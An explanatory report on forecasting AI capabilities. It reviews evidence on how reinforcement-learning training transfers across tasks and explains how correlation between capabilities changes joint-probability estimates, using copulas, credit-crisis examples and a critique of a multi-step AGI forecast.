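Practice can matter a great deal for zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Guru, which includes such puzzles, scored 39.4%. Three models of the same size, which other teams trained from the same starting point but mainly on mathematics and science, scored 1.0% or less. Their training also differed in other ways, so this comparison isolates the effect of practice less well than the single-domain experiments do. The gap persisted at 32 billion parameters,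 where the Guru-trained model scored 45.2% and the better of two rivals scored 1.2%.

Training that improves one skill can also harm another. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on harder mathematics problems, it scored about 6 points higher on AIME than when they trained it on problems of mixed difficulty, but 9 points lower on a simple programming test.

Training on all six domains together usually worked at least as well as training on one. The mixture kept each domain's 3,000 problems, so adding 15,000 from the other five did little harm. This makes the contingent world more plausible, because a developer can add many separate skills to one model without damaging the others.

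### Does mathematics help with law and medicine?

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found less transfer. It compared 18 open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the same models before reinforcement learning. On average, the training raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points in the domains it covered and lowered it by 3.2 points elsewhere. Changes outside the training domains ranged from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 24. Eight of the 18 models didn't improve even in their own domains, so some of the poor transfer may have occurred because the training didn't work.

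Their controlled experiment avoids much of this problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming, or other subjects that rely on knowledge. Training on mathematics helped with programming, but not with law, medicine or finance. Overall, it raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered scores in the other domains by 1.8 points. In a different model with 3 billion parameters, it raised mathematics scores by 6.5 points and scores outside mathematics by only 1.4 points.

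Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and programming proceed in exact steps, while a legal question may require interpreting a long document or weighing conflicting evidence. Huan and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this explanation, because scores on their healthcare test rose by less than 3 points, the smallest gain among their reasoning tests.

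Training on the knowledge subjects did improve mathematics, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that less structured reasoning includes the skills for structured reasoning. Thomson's theory allows for this asymmetry. Suppose a broad test uses 800 elementary skills, a narrow test uses 200, and they share 160. Practising every skill in the broad test would improve 80% of the skills in the narrow one, while practising every skill in the narrow test would improve only 20% of those in the broad one.

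But the model trained on knowledge subjects got worse at those subjects. If the training had taught the model the broad skills those subjects require, its scores on them should have risen too. A simpler explanation is that the model already knew a lot of mathematics and the training made it better at using that knowledge.

### New skills or better use of old ones

Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. On the AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the version trained by reinforcement learning at 64 attempts, so it could evidently reach many of the same answers, but less often. The larger trained model stayed ahead of its own original however many attempts were allowed, and the trained models of both sizes solved zebra puzzles that the originals could not. Reinforcement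 learning therefore sometimes teaches new skills, but the clearest case in that experiment was a kind of puzzle the models had practised.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides further evidence that the choice of training problems may matter little for mathematics. In models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Chat requests are unlikely to teach much mathematics, so the trained models probably learned most of it before this training.

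This kind of transfer is real and useful, but it depends on what the developer already put into the model, so it gives little reason to expect progress on a task that is missing from both the pretraining text and the later training.

Some evidence suggests that capabilities share an underlying ability, which is obscured when models have practised some tasks more than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) finds that model rankings often differ between two benchmarks, but become much more similar after every model has practised each task. However, its example compares GSM8K and MathQA, which both consist of mathematical word problems, so the result suggests a shared mathematical ability but isn't evidence of one that extends to law or driving.

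### What models learn from games

Games provide a stronger test because they look so different from school subjects. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained language models by having them play tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with a three-card deck) against themselves, without any mathematics problems. Across eight reasoning benchmarks, six of them mathematical, the average score rose from 34.0% to 44.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 39.5% to 49.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

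Liu and colleagues found that the models used some of the same reasoning methods in games and mathematics, such as checking each possible case and calculating expected value. These could be the elementary skills that Thomson had in mind. But the smaller model reached 43.4% after playing only Kuhn poker, a three-card game that can't teach much competition mathematics. Another 8-billion-parameter model, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, gained only 2 points. Both results suggest that much of the benefit came from teaching raw models to use knowledge they already had. However, Liu and colleagues report that a model already trained in reasoning also benefited, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

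In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter vision model. Training it on the arcade game Snake and a puzzle about rotated objects improved its performance on visual mathematics questions, although the training included no equations or worked solutions. The game instructions did include some mathematical advice, such as how to calculate the distance to the nearest apple, and Xie and colleagues found that this advice helped the transfer.

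The model also improved at Atari games it had never played. Its total score rose from 1,253 before training to 2,251 after. The gain was less general than that total suggests, because 700 of the extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man. The model improved at five of the seven games, stayed the same at Pong and got worse at Breakout.

Training on other games helped with fewer kinds of task. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports that training on Tetris or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, helped models with other games and with planning but not with mathematics or database questions. *Stratagem* (2026) suggests that results differ because a reward for winning reinforces whatever wins, whether that is a general way of reasoning or a trick that works in only one game. It reports substantial gains in mathematics and programming from a method that adds a reward for abstract reasoning.

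Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and none of those with games or single subjects used models with more than 32 billion. Transfer might be stronger in the much larger models that leading companies build, but Hu and colleagues found no such trend in the sizes they tested. The tasks were also mostly single questions. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not covered transfer well for agents that take many steps, although most real work requires many steps.

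### Why developers buy so many training environments

Companies are investing heavily in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that an AI can practise and a computer can score. Many imitate the work of a particular industry. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence than Claudiness for the contingent world. If practice at programming made a model equally good at accounting, a developer would have little reason to pay for accounting environments.

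Epoch also replies that developers may be buying training environments for specific fields even though general training transfers very well. Suppose general training raises a model's accounting score by 6 points, and an accounting environment would add another 4. A company that wants to sell to accountants might still buy the environment, because a rival with those 4 points could win the customers. Direct practice can therefore be worth its price even when transfer is strong, so spending on it doesn't show that transfer is weak.

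Transfer may also come from training on a large variety of environments. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on progressively larger collections of environments and tested them on 50 held-out environments. Every model did better as the number of training environments grew. More training in the same environments was not enough, even though each could generate unlimited problems.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that reinforcement learning on a wide range of artificial agent tasks raised the scores of one of the leading open models of the time on three separate benchmarks of tool use. Reinforcement learning limited to programming and web search did not raise those scores. If one ability governed all agent work, training on programming and search should have raised them too.

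Other developers of training methods have reached similar conclusions. *Agent World Model* (2026) released 1,000 artificial environments for practising tool use and found that agents trained in them could handle unfamiliar ones. *SPADE* (2026) describes a growing consensus that the next advances in AI agents will come from more environments rather than better algorithms. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) also recommends more environments, but warns that agents trained in a few fixed ones often fail badly when the rules change.

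These results suggest we are somewhere between Epoch's two worlds. Practice on enough different tasks seems to help with new tasks of a similar kind, so developers don't have to train for each one separately. But the unfamiliar environments in these tests were also software with automatic scoring, so the results don't show whether training on a thousand such environments would help with a task that is physical or hard to check. Epoch quotes the writer Steve Newman, who considers it one of the "trillion dollar questions" how far developers can get by adding an enormous number of tasks to training.

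### What forecasters think about transfer

The answer could substantially change some forecasters' timelines. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil gave median estimates of 13, 4 and 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. All three said they would shorten their timelines substantially if AI became much better at transfer, for example if an AI trained on one type of video game could quickly learn another. Cotra and Erdil did not expect that improvement within the next few years.

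Erdil doubted that AI would greatly speed up the economy or its own development. One of his main reasons was that AI is worse than people at carrying skills over to new fields. Cotra thought this weakness mattered less, because developers could train AI directly for machine-learning research even if the weakness remained. In her view, AI could speed up AI research before it could do many ordinary office jobs. How soon it could do those jobs would then depend on whether developers trained it for them, or whether the faster research made AI better at transferring skills.

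## How does correlation change the probability that every required capability arrives by a date?

When a target needs several capabilities, a positive correlation between their arrival dates makes it more likely that all of them will have arrived by any given date. If any one of the capabilities would be enough, the correlation makes it less likely that the target will be met by then. A forecaster therefore needs to know how strongly the dates depend on each other and whether the target requires all of the capabilities or only one.

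### The chain rule and the product rule

The formula for the joint probability of two events extends to three or more:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the chain rule. It is exact for any events in any order, however they depend on each other.

Take the five capabilities from the start of this report, each with an 80% chance of arriving by 2035. Suppose that a forecaster who learned that one of them would arrive by then would raise the estimate for a second to 89.1%. Given two arrivals, the estimate for a third would be 92.4%, and the last two estimates would be 94.1% and 95.2%. The probability that all five arrive is then

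0.80 × 0.891 × 0.924 × 0.941 × 0.952 = 0.59

The product rule assumes independence, so it uses the marginal probability of 80% for every capability and gives 33%. Each conditional probability above is at most about 15 points above 80%, but together they nearly double the result.

Few people could confidently say how likely a fifth capability is to arrive if four particular others do. Estimating the probability of every possible outcome is even harder, since five capabilities can arrive or fail to arrive in 32 combinations. Forecasters can instead calculate limits on the probability that all five arrive, which hold for any kind of dependence, or use a model that needs fewer numbers.

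### Limits that hold for any dependence

All the capabilities can't arrive more often than the least likely one does, so the joint probability is at most the smallest marginal probability. There is also a lower limit. The target fails if any capability is missing, and it fails most often when no two capabilities are ever missing together. For n capabilities,

joint probability ≥ sum of the marginal probabilities − (n − 1)

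or zero, if that number is negative. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, gives both limits for two events and credits them to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The table applies them to five capabilities with equal chances.

| Chance of each capability | Lowest possible joint probability | If independent | Highest possible joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
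| 80% | 0% | 33% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 3% | 50% |

The joint probability in the third row can be zero even though each capability will probably arrive. Suppose a developer has five projects but only enough staff to finish four, so it drops one at random and finishes the others. Each project has an 80% chance of success, but the developer never completes all five. Competition for staff or computing power could therefore make the joint probability lower than the product of the individual probabilities, so independence is not the most pessimistic assumption.

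The upper limit is most useful when one capability is much less likely than the others. If the five chances are 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 40%, the joint probability is 19% if the capabilities are independent, and at most 40% however correlated they are.

### The one-factor Gaussian copula

For most forecasts, these limits are too far apart to help much. A forecaster can choose a point between them using a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. Li stresses that the separate distributions never determine the joint one, so the choice of copula is an extra assumption.

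The Gaussian copula links the distributions through correlated normal variables. *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (2014) calls its simplest version, which has one shared factor, the most common copula in credit risk, where analysts use it to estimate how many borrowers will default together. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) credits Oldrich Vasicek with developing the first such model in finance, between 1987 and 1991, for pools of bank loans. Vasicek modelled only whether companies defaulted within a single period, and Li extended the approach to the time of default, which makes it suitable for arrival dates too.

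For AI capabilities, the model gives each one a progress score:

score = √ρ × shared factor + √(1 − ρ) × own factor

The shared factor might represent growth in computing power, and the own factor anything that affects only that capability. The factors are independent normal variables with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two capabilities' scores. A capability with an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 arrives by then if its score is above −0.84, because 80% of a standard normal distribution lies above that point.

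Once we know the shared factor, the capabilities are independent, so the product rule is correct again. If the shared factor equals z, the chance for each capability is

N((0.84 + √ρ × z) / √(1 − ρ))

where N gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. With ρ = 0.7 and an average shared factor, each capability has a 94% chance and all five arrive 73% of the time. If the shared factor is one standard deviation better than average, all five are almost certain. If it is one standard deviation worse, each capability still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all five is only 3%. Averaging over every possible value of the shared factor gives 59%. The conditional probabilities in the chain-rule example came from this model.

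The next table shows the results for other correlations. In every row, each capability has an 80% chance.

| Correlation ρ | Second capability arrives, given that the first does | All five arrive | One to four arrive | None arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 33% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 51% | 46% | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 89% | 59% | 36% | 5.2% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 69% | 21% | 11% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

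Even with a correlation of 0.9, the joint probability is 11 points below the marginal probability of 80%. So a forecaster who believes capabilities are strongly correlated still shouldn't use the marginal probability for the whole set.

The expected number of arrivals is four in every row, but correlation moves probability from the middle of the range to both ends. MacKenzie and Spears describe the same pattern in Vasicek's model. In a large pool of loans that each have a 2% chance of default, the expected loss is 2% at any correlation. At a correlation of 0.01, losses cluster around 2%. At 0.99, the distribution has two peaks, and the lender loses either almost nothing or almost everything.

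Correlation raises the probability by a much larger factor at early dates. When each capability has only a 20% chance of having arrived, the probability of all five is 0.03% if they are independent and 5.2% at a correlation of 0.7, about 160 times as high. When each has an 80% chance, the same correlation multiplies the probability by only 1.8. Someone who assumes independence may therefore underestimate the probability by a much larger factor for the next few years than for the distant future.

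Two other correlations are easy to mistake for ρ in this formula. One is the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found between test scores, which describes differences among existing models, not uncertainty about future dates. The other is the correlation between the yes-or-no outcomes, which is only 0.46 when ρ is 0.7 and each capability has an 80% chance. This second correlation also changes with the deadline. In Li's example of two companies with ρ = 0.1, the correlation between their defaults is 0.021 over six months and 0.038 over twelve. A forecaster may find it easier to estimate how much the arrival of one capability would raise the probability of another, then find the matching row.

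### When the target needs every capability

If a target needs several capabilities that developers work on in parallel, it arrives when the last capability does. To simulate this, a forecaster can adapt Li's method for simulating default times. The forecaster draws correlated scores, one for each capability, and converts each score into a date using the forecast for that capability. Suppose each date has a normal distribution with a mean of 2032 and a standard deviation of five years. A score of +0.6 then means arrival three years early, in 2029. The forecaster records the latest of the five dates and repeats the process thousands of times.

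With equal correlations, we can also find the average directly. The latest of five independent normal variables is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. The shared factor moves all five dates together, so on average it makes the last one neither earlier nor later. Only the own factors spread the dates apart, and they have a standard deviation of 5 × √(1 − ρ) years. The expected date of the last arrival is therefore

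2032 + 1.163 × 5 × √(1 − ρ)

This gives about 2037.8 if the dates are independent, 2035.2 if their correlation is 0.7, and 2032 if it is 1. The forecast for each capability is the same in all three cases, but the target arrives almost six years later if the dates are independent than if they are perfectly correlated.

| Date | One particular capability has arrived | All five, independent | All five, correlation 0.7 | All five, correlation 1 |
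|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | 0.01% | 3.6% | 16% |
| 2032 | 50% | 3% | 24% | 50% |
| 2037 | 84% | 42% | 66% | 84% |
| 2042 | 98% | 89% | 93% | 98% |

Correlation raises the probability that all five capabilities arrive by any given date, including late dates. The full set is therefore less likely to arrive very late, even though it is more likely that no capability has arrived by a given date. One late capability is enough to delay the full set, so it makes little difference if the other four are late as well.

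Adding requirements also delays the expected date less when capabilities are correlated. Requiring ten capabilities instead of five moves the date back by about 1.9 years if they are independent, but by only one year at a correlation of 0.7.

Negative dependence can make the last date later than independence would. *Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (2025) proves that, for normal variables with fixed individual distributions, dependence can raise the expected maximum to at most about 1.58 times its value under independence, counting any negative maximum as zero. The limit is tighter for these five dates. In the worst case, exactly one capability always falls in the latest fifth of its own distribution, and the expected last date is 2039.0, little more than a year after the independent result.

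These results are for capabilities with the same expected date, which is when correlation matters most. If four capabilities have a mean of 2032 and the fifth a mean of 2045, the fifth will almost always be last. The expected date for the whole set is then exactly 2045 if the dates are perfectly correlated, and less than five months later if they are independent. So if learning from experience is many years behind everything else, its date matters far more than its correlation with mathematics or coding.

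### When capabilities come in sequence

Some forecasts instead describe a path with several gaps, each of which developers can only start to cross after the one before. The total time is the sum of the gaps. Its mean is the sum of their means, whatever the correlation, but its spread is not fixed in the same way. For n gaps that each have a standard deviation of s,

standard deviation of the total = s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

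If the gaps are independent, a slow one will often be offset by a fast one, but correlated gaps tend to be slow or fast together. With six gaps and a correlation of 0.7, the value used in the timeline forecast for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the standard deviation of the total time is √4.5, or about 2.1, times its value under independence.

Suppose each of the six gaps takes a year on average, with a standard deviation of six months. The total averages six years whatever the correlation. If the total is roughly normally distributed, the chance of finishing in under three years is 0.7% with independent gaps and 12% at a correlation of 0.7. The chance of taking more than nine years rises by the same amount. So when capabilities arrive in sequence, correlation makes both very early and very late completion more likely.

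Correlation can change the median total even though it doesn't change the mean. Gaps can't be shorter than zero but can be very long, so forecasters often give them a skewed distribution, such as the lognormal. A lognormal gap with a mean and standard deviation of one year has a median of only 0.71 years. Six such gaps have a median total of 4.2 years if they are perfectly correlated and about five and a half years if they are independent. The independent median is higher because the six gaps will probably include some long ones, which bring the total closer to its mean. A forecaster who adds correlation could therefore report an earlier median without becoming more optimistic about any gap.

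The gaps may also be negatively correlated. If the first milestone has an unusually strict threshold, AI will pass it late, but by then developers may have done much of the work for the second. This lengthens the first gap and shortens the second, so the total changes little.

### When any one of several routes is enough

Developers may have several ways to reach the same result. The StarCraft systems, for example, handled hidden information with either a learned memory or a separate prediction module. If either of two routes would be enough,

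P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Correlation makes it more likely that both routes succeed, which lowers the chance that at least one does. If two routes each have a 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% if they are independent, 41% at a correlation of 0.7, and 30% if they are perfectly correlated. The maximum is 60%, when the two routes never both succeed.

Insurers traditionally treated spouses' deaths as independent when valuing annuities that pay as long as either spouse is alive. But when one spouse dies, the other becomes more likely to die. MacKenzie and Spears report that three actuarial researchers used copulas to model this correlation and found that it reduced the annuities' value by around 5%.

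Li calculated a much larger effect for a contract that pays a dollar if any of five companies defaults within two years. Each company has an 18% chance of defaulting in that time. After discounting for interest, the contract is worth 58 cents if the companies are independent and 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated. With perfect correlation, covering twenty companies instead of five would not raise its value. By the same reasoning, if twenty AI laboratories all follow one method, the chance that at least one succeeds may be little higher than the chance for a single laboratory.

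This is why reliability engineers allow for common-cause failure. Suppose a power station has two pumps and needs only one, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both pumps fail in the same year is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a flood that disables both. Each pump still has a 1% chance of failing, but the chance that both fail rises to 0.001 + 0.009², or about 1 in 900.

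Treating capabilities as correlated doesn't always make a forecast more optimistic, because many AI targets combine required capabilities with alternative routes. For example, a target might need planning, which has an 80% chance of arriving by the date, and state estimation, which developers could achieve by either of two routes with a 50% chance each. If everything is independent, the probability of meeting the target is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. At a correlation of 0.7 it is 59%, because planning and state estimation are more likely to arrive together, but the two routes are also more likely to fail together, and these effects nearly cancel. With perfect correlation, the probability falls to 50%.

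### Where a single correlation misleads

A single value of ρ gives every pair of capabilities the same correlation. The evidence on transfer suggests that some pairs, such as mathematics and programming, are much more closely linked than others, such as mathematics and driving.

Suppose three of five capabilities always arrive together and the other two are independent of everything else. Each still has an 80% chance by the deadline. The three linked capabilities behave as one, so the joint probability is 0.8³, or 51%. Only three of the ten pairs are correlated, which gives an average correlation of 0.3. The one-factor model with a correlation of 0.3 gives a joint probability of 44%, so the result depends on how the correlations are arranged as well as on their average.

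Credit markets made this simplification on a large scale before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks sold contracts called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which divided the losses on a pool of debts into layers. An investor might cover only the losses between 3% and 6% of the pool, so the contract's value depended on how many borrowers defaulted together. *Credit Models and the Crisis* (Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti, 2009) explains that a typical pool of 125 companies has 7,750 pairwise correlations, and that the market replaced them all with one.

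Traders then worked backwards from market prices to find the correlation that would produce them. They got different correlations for different layers of the same pool, so no single version of the model matched all the prices. For example, the layer covering losses from 3% to 6% might imply one correlation and the layer from 6% to 9% another, even though both depended on the same companies over the same period.

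Brigo and colleagues had published warnings about this in 2006. They also fitted more flexible models and found that prices before the crisis implied a real chance of whole groups of companies defaulting together. In one month, from September to October 2008, seven major financial institutions failed or needed rescue, including Lehman Brothers and three Icelandic banks.

In *Recipe for Disaster* (2009), Salmon blamed Li's copula formula for helping to bring down the financial system. Brigo and colleagues argue that blaming the models alone is a very limited view, and point to bad data, fraud, excessive borrowing and reliance on rating agencies. MacKenzie and Spears take a middle position, writing that the copula "was implicated" but that Salmon's argument needs qualification. The narrower warning for forecasters is that a model can match each separate probability and still be badly wrong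 about how often extreme outcomes happen together.

Part of the problem is the Gaussian copula itself, in which dependence weakens at the extremes. At a correlation of 0.7, if one capability arrives in the earliest 20% of its distribution, another has a 56% chance of doing the same. That chance falls to 39% for the earliest 5% and 27% for the earliest 1%, and it approaches zero as the outcomes become more extreme. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* defines tail dependence as the limit of this chance, and notes that when the limit is zero, very large events appear to happen essentially independently. Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) proved in *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* that the usual measures had not missed stronger dependence elsewhere in the Gaussian copula, and saw this as a further reason to replace it with copulas that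 have more tail dependence.

Li describes a simple alternative that mixes two cases. Extended to five capabilities, it assumes that with some probability all five arrive at exactly the same point in their own distributions, and that otherwise they arrive independently. If that probability is 46%, any two capabilities are as likely to both arrive by the 80% date as in the Gaussian model with a correlation of 0.7, but the other results differ.

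| Outcome | Gaussian copula, correlation 0.7 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Two particular capabilities arrive by the 80% date | 71% | 71% |
| All five arrive by the 80% date | 59% | 54% |
| None arrives by the 80% date | 5% | 9% |
| All five arrive by the date when each has a 1% chance | 0.05% | 0.46% |

Under the mixture model, it is almost nine times as likely that all five capabilities arrive extremely early. Knowing exactly how each pair of capabilities behaves at the 80% date would not be enough to determine which model is right.

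When a forecaster can name a common cause, modeling it directly is often clearer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a war or a ban on large training runs stops all five required capabilities from arriving by 2035. If neither happens, each capability has an 88.9% chance of arriving, independently of the rest, which makes its overall chance 80%. The probability that all five arrive is then 0.9 × 0.889^5, or 50%, and the probability that none arrives is 10%. A Gaussian copula with the same 80% chance for each capability and 50% chance for all five would give only about a 2% chance that none arrives.

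## What happens when a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of many required steps?

A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of many required steps can get a very small number even if every step is likely. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give 35%, and ten with a 75% chance each give 5.6%. The multiplication is correct by the chain rule as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. Critics of the method doubt that people can estimate such probabilities well or that they list the right steps.

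### Ten steps to 0.4%

In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on questions including how likely AGI was by 2043. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, put the chance at 0.4%. They expected stunning progress in AI by then, but the contest required AI that could do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. They took this to mean $25 an hour, including robot bodies and a share of the training cost, with the AI already in use on a large scale.

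| Step | Chance, if earlier steps succeed | Chance of getting this far | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | Driving and radiology had proved harder than expected |
| 2. AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% | Many skills take years of practice |
| 3. Running the AI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | The cost must fall about 100,000-fold |
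| 4. Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% | Robots are much worse than human bodies |
| 5. Companies build enough chips and power plants | 46% | 1.1% | The need could be enormous |
| 6. Regulation doesn't cause too long a delay | 70% | 0.74% | People may fear for their jobs and safety |
| 7. AI doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% | Advanced AI may itself advise caution |
| 8. War doesn't | 70% | 0.47% | China may invade Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips |
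| 9. A pandemic doesn't | 90% | 0.42% | Engineered viruses may become easier to make |
| 10. A depression doesn't | 95% | 0.40% | Investment could collapse |

The exact product is 0.3996%, or about 1 in 250. The five technical steps alone give 1.1%, and the other five give 38%.

Step 3 lowers the result most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. Running that many on 2023 chips would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, and they expected chips to become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective. They had little idea how much computation AGI would need, so they gave a 10% chance to each of ten levels, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to many thousands of brains. Combining those chances with their forecast for chips gives step 3 a probability of 16%.

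Small changes to every step add up quickly. Halving the chance of failure at each step raises the result from 0.4% to 12%. To reach 10%, the ten probabilities would have to average about 79%, and to reach 50%, about 93%. (These are geometric averages, the right kind for numbers that someone will multiply.)

### Does the calculation ignore correlation?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their probabilities already assume success in the earlier steps. If so, the 0.4% already accounts for correlation between the steps, and raising it for that reason would count the correlation twice.

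This assumption raised some of their estimates and lowered others. In a world on track for cheap AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than they otherwise would, so their 46% for step 5 is much higher than it would be without the earlier successes. For an example of a lowered estimate, a country that sees a rival close to AGI might attack, so they raised the chance of a severe war to 40%. They give such a war a 75% chance of delaying AGI past the deadline, which makes a 30% chance of failure and leaves 70% for step 8. Even if capabilities are positively correlated with one another, technical success can still make political stability less likely.

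Readers who think that some steps would almost always succeed or fail together can keep the least likely of them and set the rest to 100%. If all five technical steps were linked, their combined probability would be 16%, and the overall forecast would be 6%. Even with perfect correlation among the technical steps, the forecast would therefore stay below the judges' lowest estimate, unless the 16% is too low.

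They repeat the calculation for 2100. They drop step 2, because there would be plenty of time for training, and raise the other nine to between 75% and 99%, which gives a product of 41%. The method can therefore produce a high probability, though this doesn't show that the probabilities for 2043 are right.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

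The Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this case to explain what can go wrong. The first problem is that people don't raise the probabilities of later stages enough. They know they should imagine a world in which the earlier stages succeeded, but supposing a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one would.

The probability of a later step can rise a lot if the earlier steps succeed. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages. There is a 20% chance that the candidate is strong and passes any stage 95% of the time, and an 80% chance that the candidate is weak and passes only 39% of the time. At the start, the chance of passing any given stage is about 50%. But a candidate who has passed four is probably strong, so the chance of passing the fifth is about 89%. The chance of passing all six is 15%, almost ten times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying six 50% chances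 together.

People also treat stages as necessary when they can be avoided. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to secure the nomination without that fight.

The third problem is that people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If ten steps each have a true chance of 98%, all ten succeed 82% of the time. A forecaster who cautiously says 90% for each gets 35%. Someone who wants a low answer can get one by listing more steps.

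Yudkowsky calls this style of reasoning "a doomed methodology" and concludes that nobody should use it. That goes too far, because the same habits can also inflate a forecast that combines the probabilities of alternative routes. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* compares the two cases. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18%, but a forecaster who estimates 10% for each gets 65%.

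### Did the AGI forecast make these mistakes?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's error and believe they avoided it. Their own figures suggest that they didn't avoid it entirely.

Steps 1 and 2 seem to overlap. As part of its case against a higher probability for step 1, the paper lists 31 predictions about self-driving cars, 27 of which had already proved too optimistic. It attributes the delay partly to how slow and expensive it is to learn on real roads, but slow learning in the real world is also the main obstacle in step 2. The paper also predicts that the missing algorithms in step 1 will involve gathering feedback on a massive scale and training in parallel across many jobs, which is close to what step 2 requires.

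A reader asked what the 60% covered and was told that it meant algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. Step 2 covers the difficulty of practising in the real world, which matters more if the algorithms arrive late, since arrival in 2038, for example, would leave little time for training. This separates the steps somewhat, but "realistic amounts of time" already seems to include much of step 2.

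The reply also reveals a problem with treating each step as yes or no. The 60% for step 1 includes cases where the algorithms arrive in 2028 and others where they arrive in 2042. Early arrival would leave more time for training and for building factories, and less time for a war or pandemic to interfere. The probabilities of later steps therefore depend on when step 1 succeeds, as well as whether it does.

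The probability for step 5 doesn't seem to fully reflect success in step 3. In almost two-thirds of the cases that pass step 3, AGI needs no more than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computation. Running enough of these AIs to do a tenth of the world's work would take roughly 300,000 to 3 million wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. Yet the estimate for step 5 gives equal weight to seven levels of need, from under 100,000 wafers to over a billion. The highest levels come from training the AI rather than running it, but an AI that needs so little computation to run would probably need less for training too. Removing the three highest levels raises the probability for step 5 from 46% to 79%.

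The 16% for step 3 also depends on a rounding choice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders sort costs into levels ten times apart, and several combinations come to exactly $25 an hour. These count as failures in the 16% estimate. If they counted as successes, the step's probability would rise to about 25%.

Finally, some people think that AI could transform the economy without robots. The table makes all these changes one after another.

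| Change, added to those above it | Result |
|---|---|
| Original forecast | 0.4% |
| Treat step 2 as part of step 1 | 1.0% |
| Raise step 5 to 79% | 1.7% |
| Count a cost of exactly $25 as a success | 2.7% |
| Drop the need for robots | 4.5% |

Each change is debatable. Together they raise the forecast more than tenfold, but it stays below 10%, so the changes alone don't justify the judges' estimates.

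The forecast could change more if AI that falls short of the target speeds up research, which the ten steps allow for only slightly. Such AI could help with learning, chips, robots and factories at once. Raising steps 2 to 5 to 90% each would give an overall probability of 15%, even with the other six unchanged.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider this unlikely. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, and computers helped design better computers, but neither caused a sudden jump in growth. They also argue that unwillingness to spend limits research more than a shortage of clever people does. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a steam engine couldn't do research to improve steam engines. But the time it takes to build a chip factory would still limit how fast even a very capable AI could spread.

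### Why people misjudge combined events

There is also evidence that when people judge a combination of events as a whole, they often make the opposite mistake and overestimate the chance that all the events will happen. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of the series to be too close to that of each event in it, so they overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

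Someone with this bias might prefer a bet that needs seven successes in a row, each 90% likely, to a bet on a coin toss, even though the first bet has only a 48% chance of winning.

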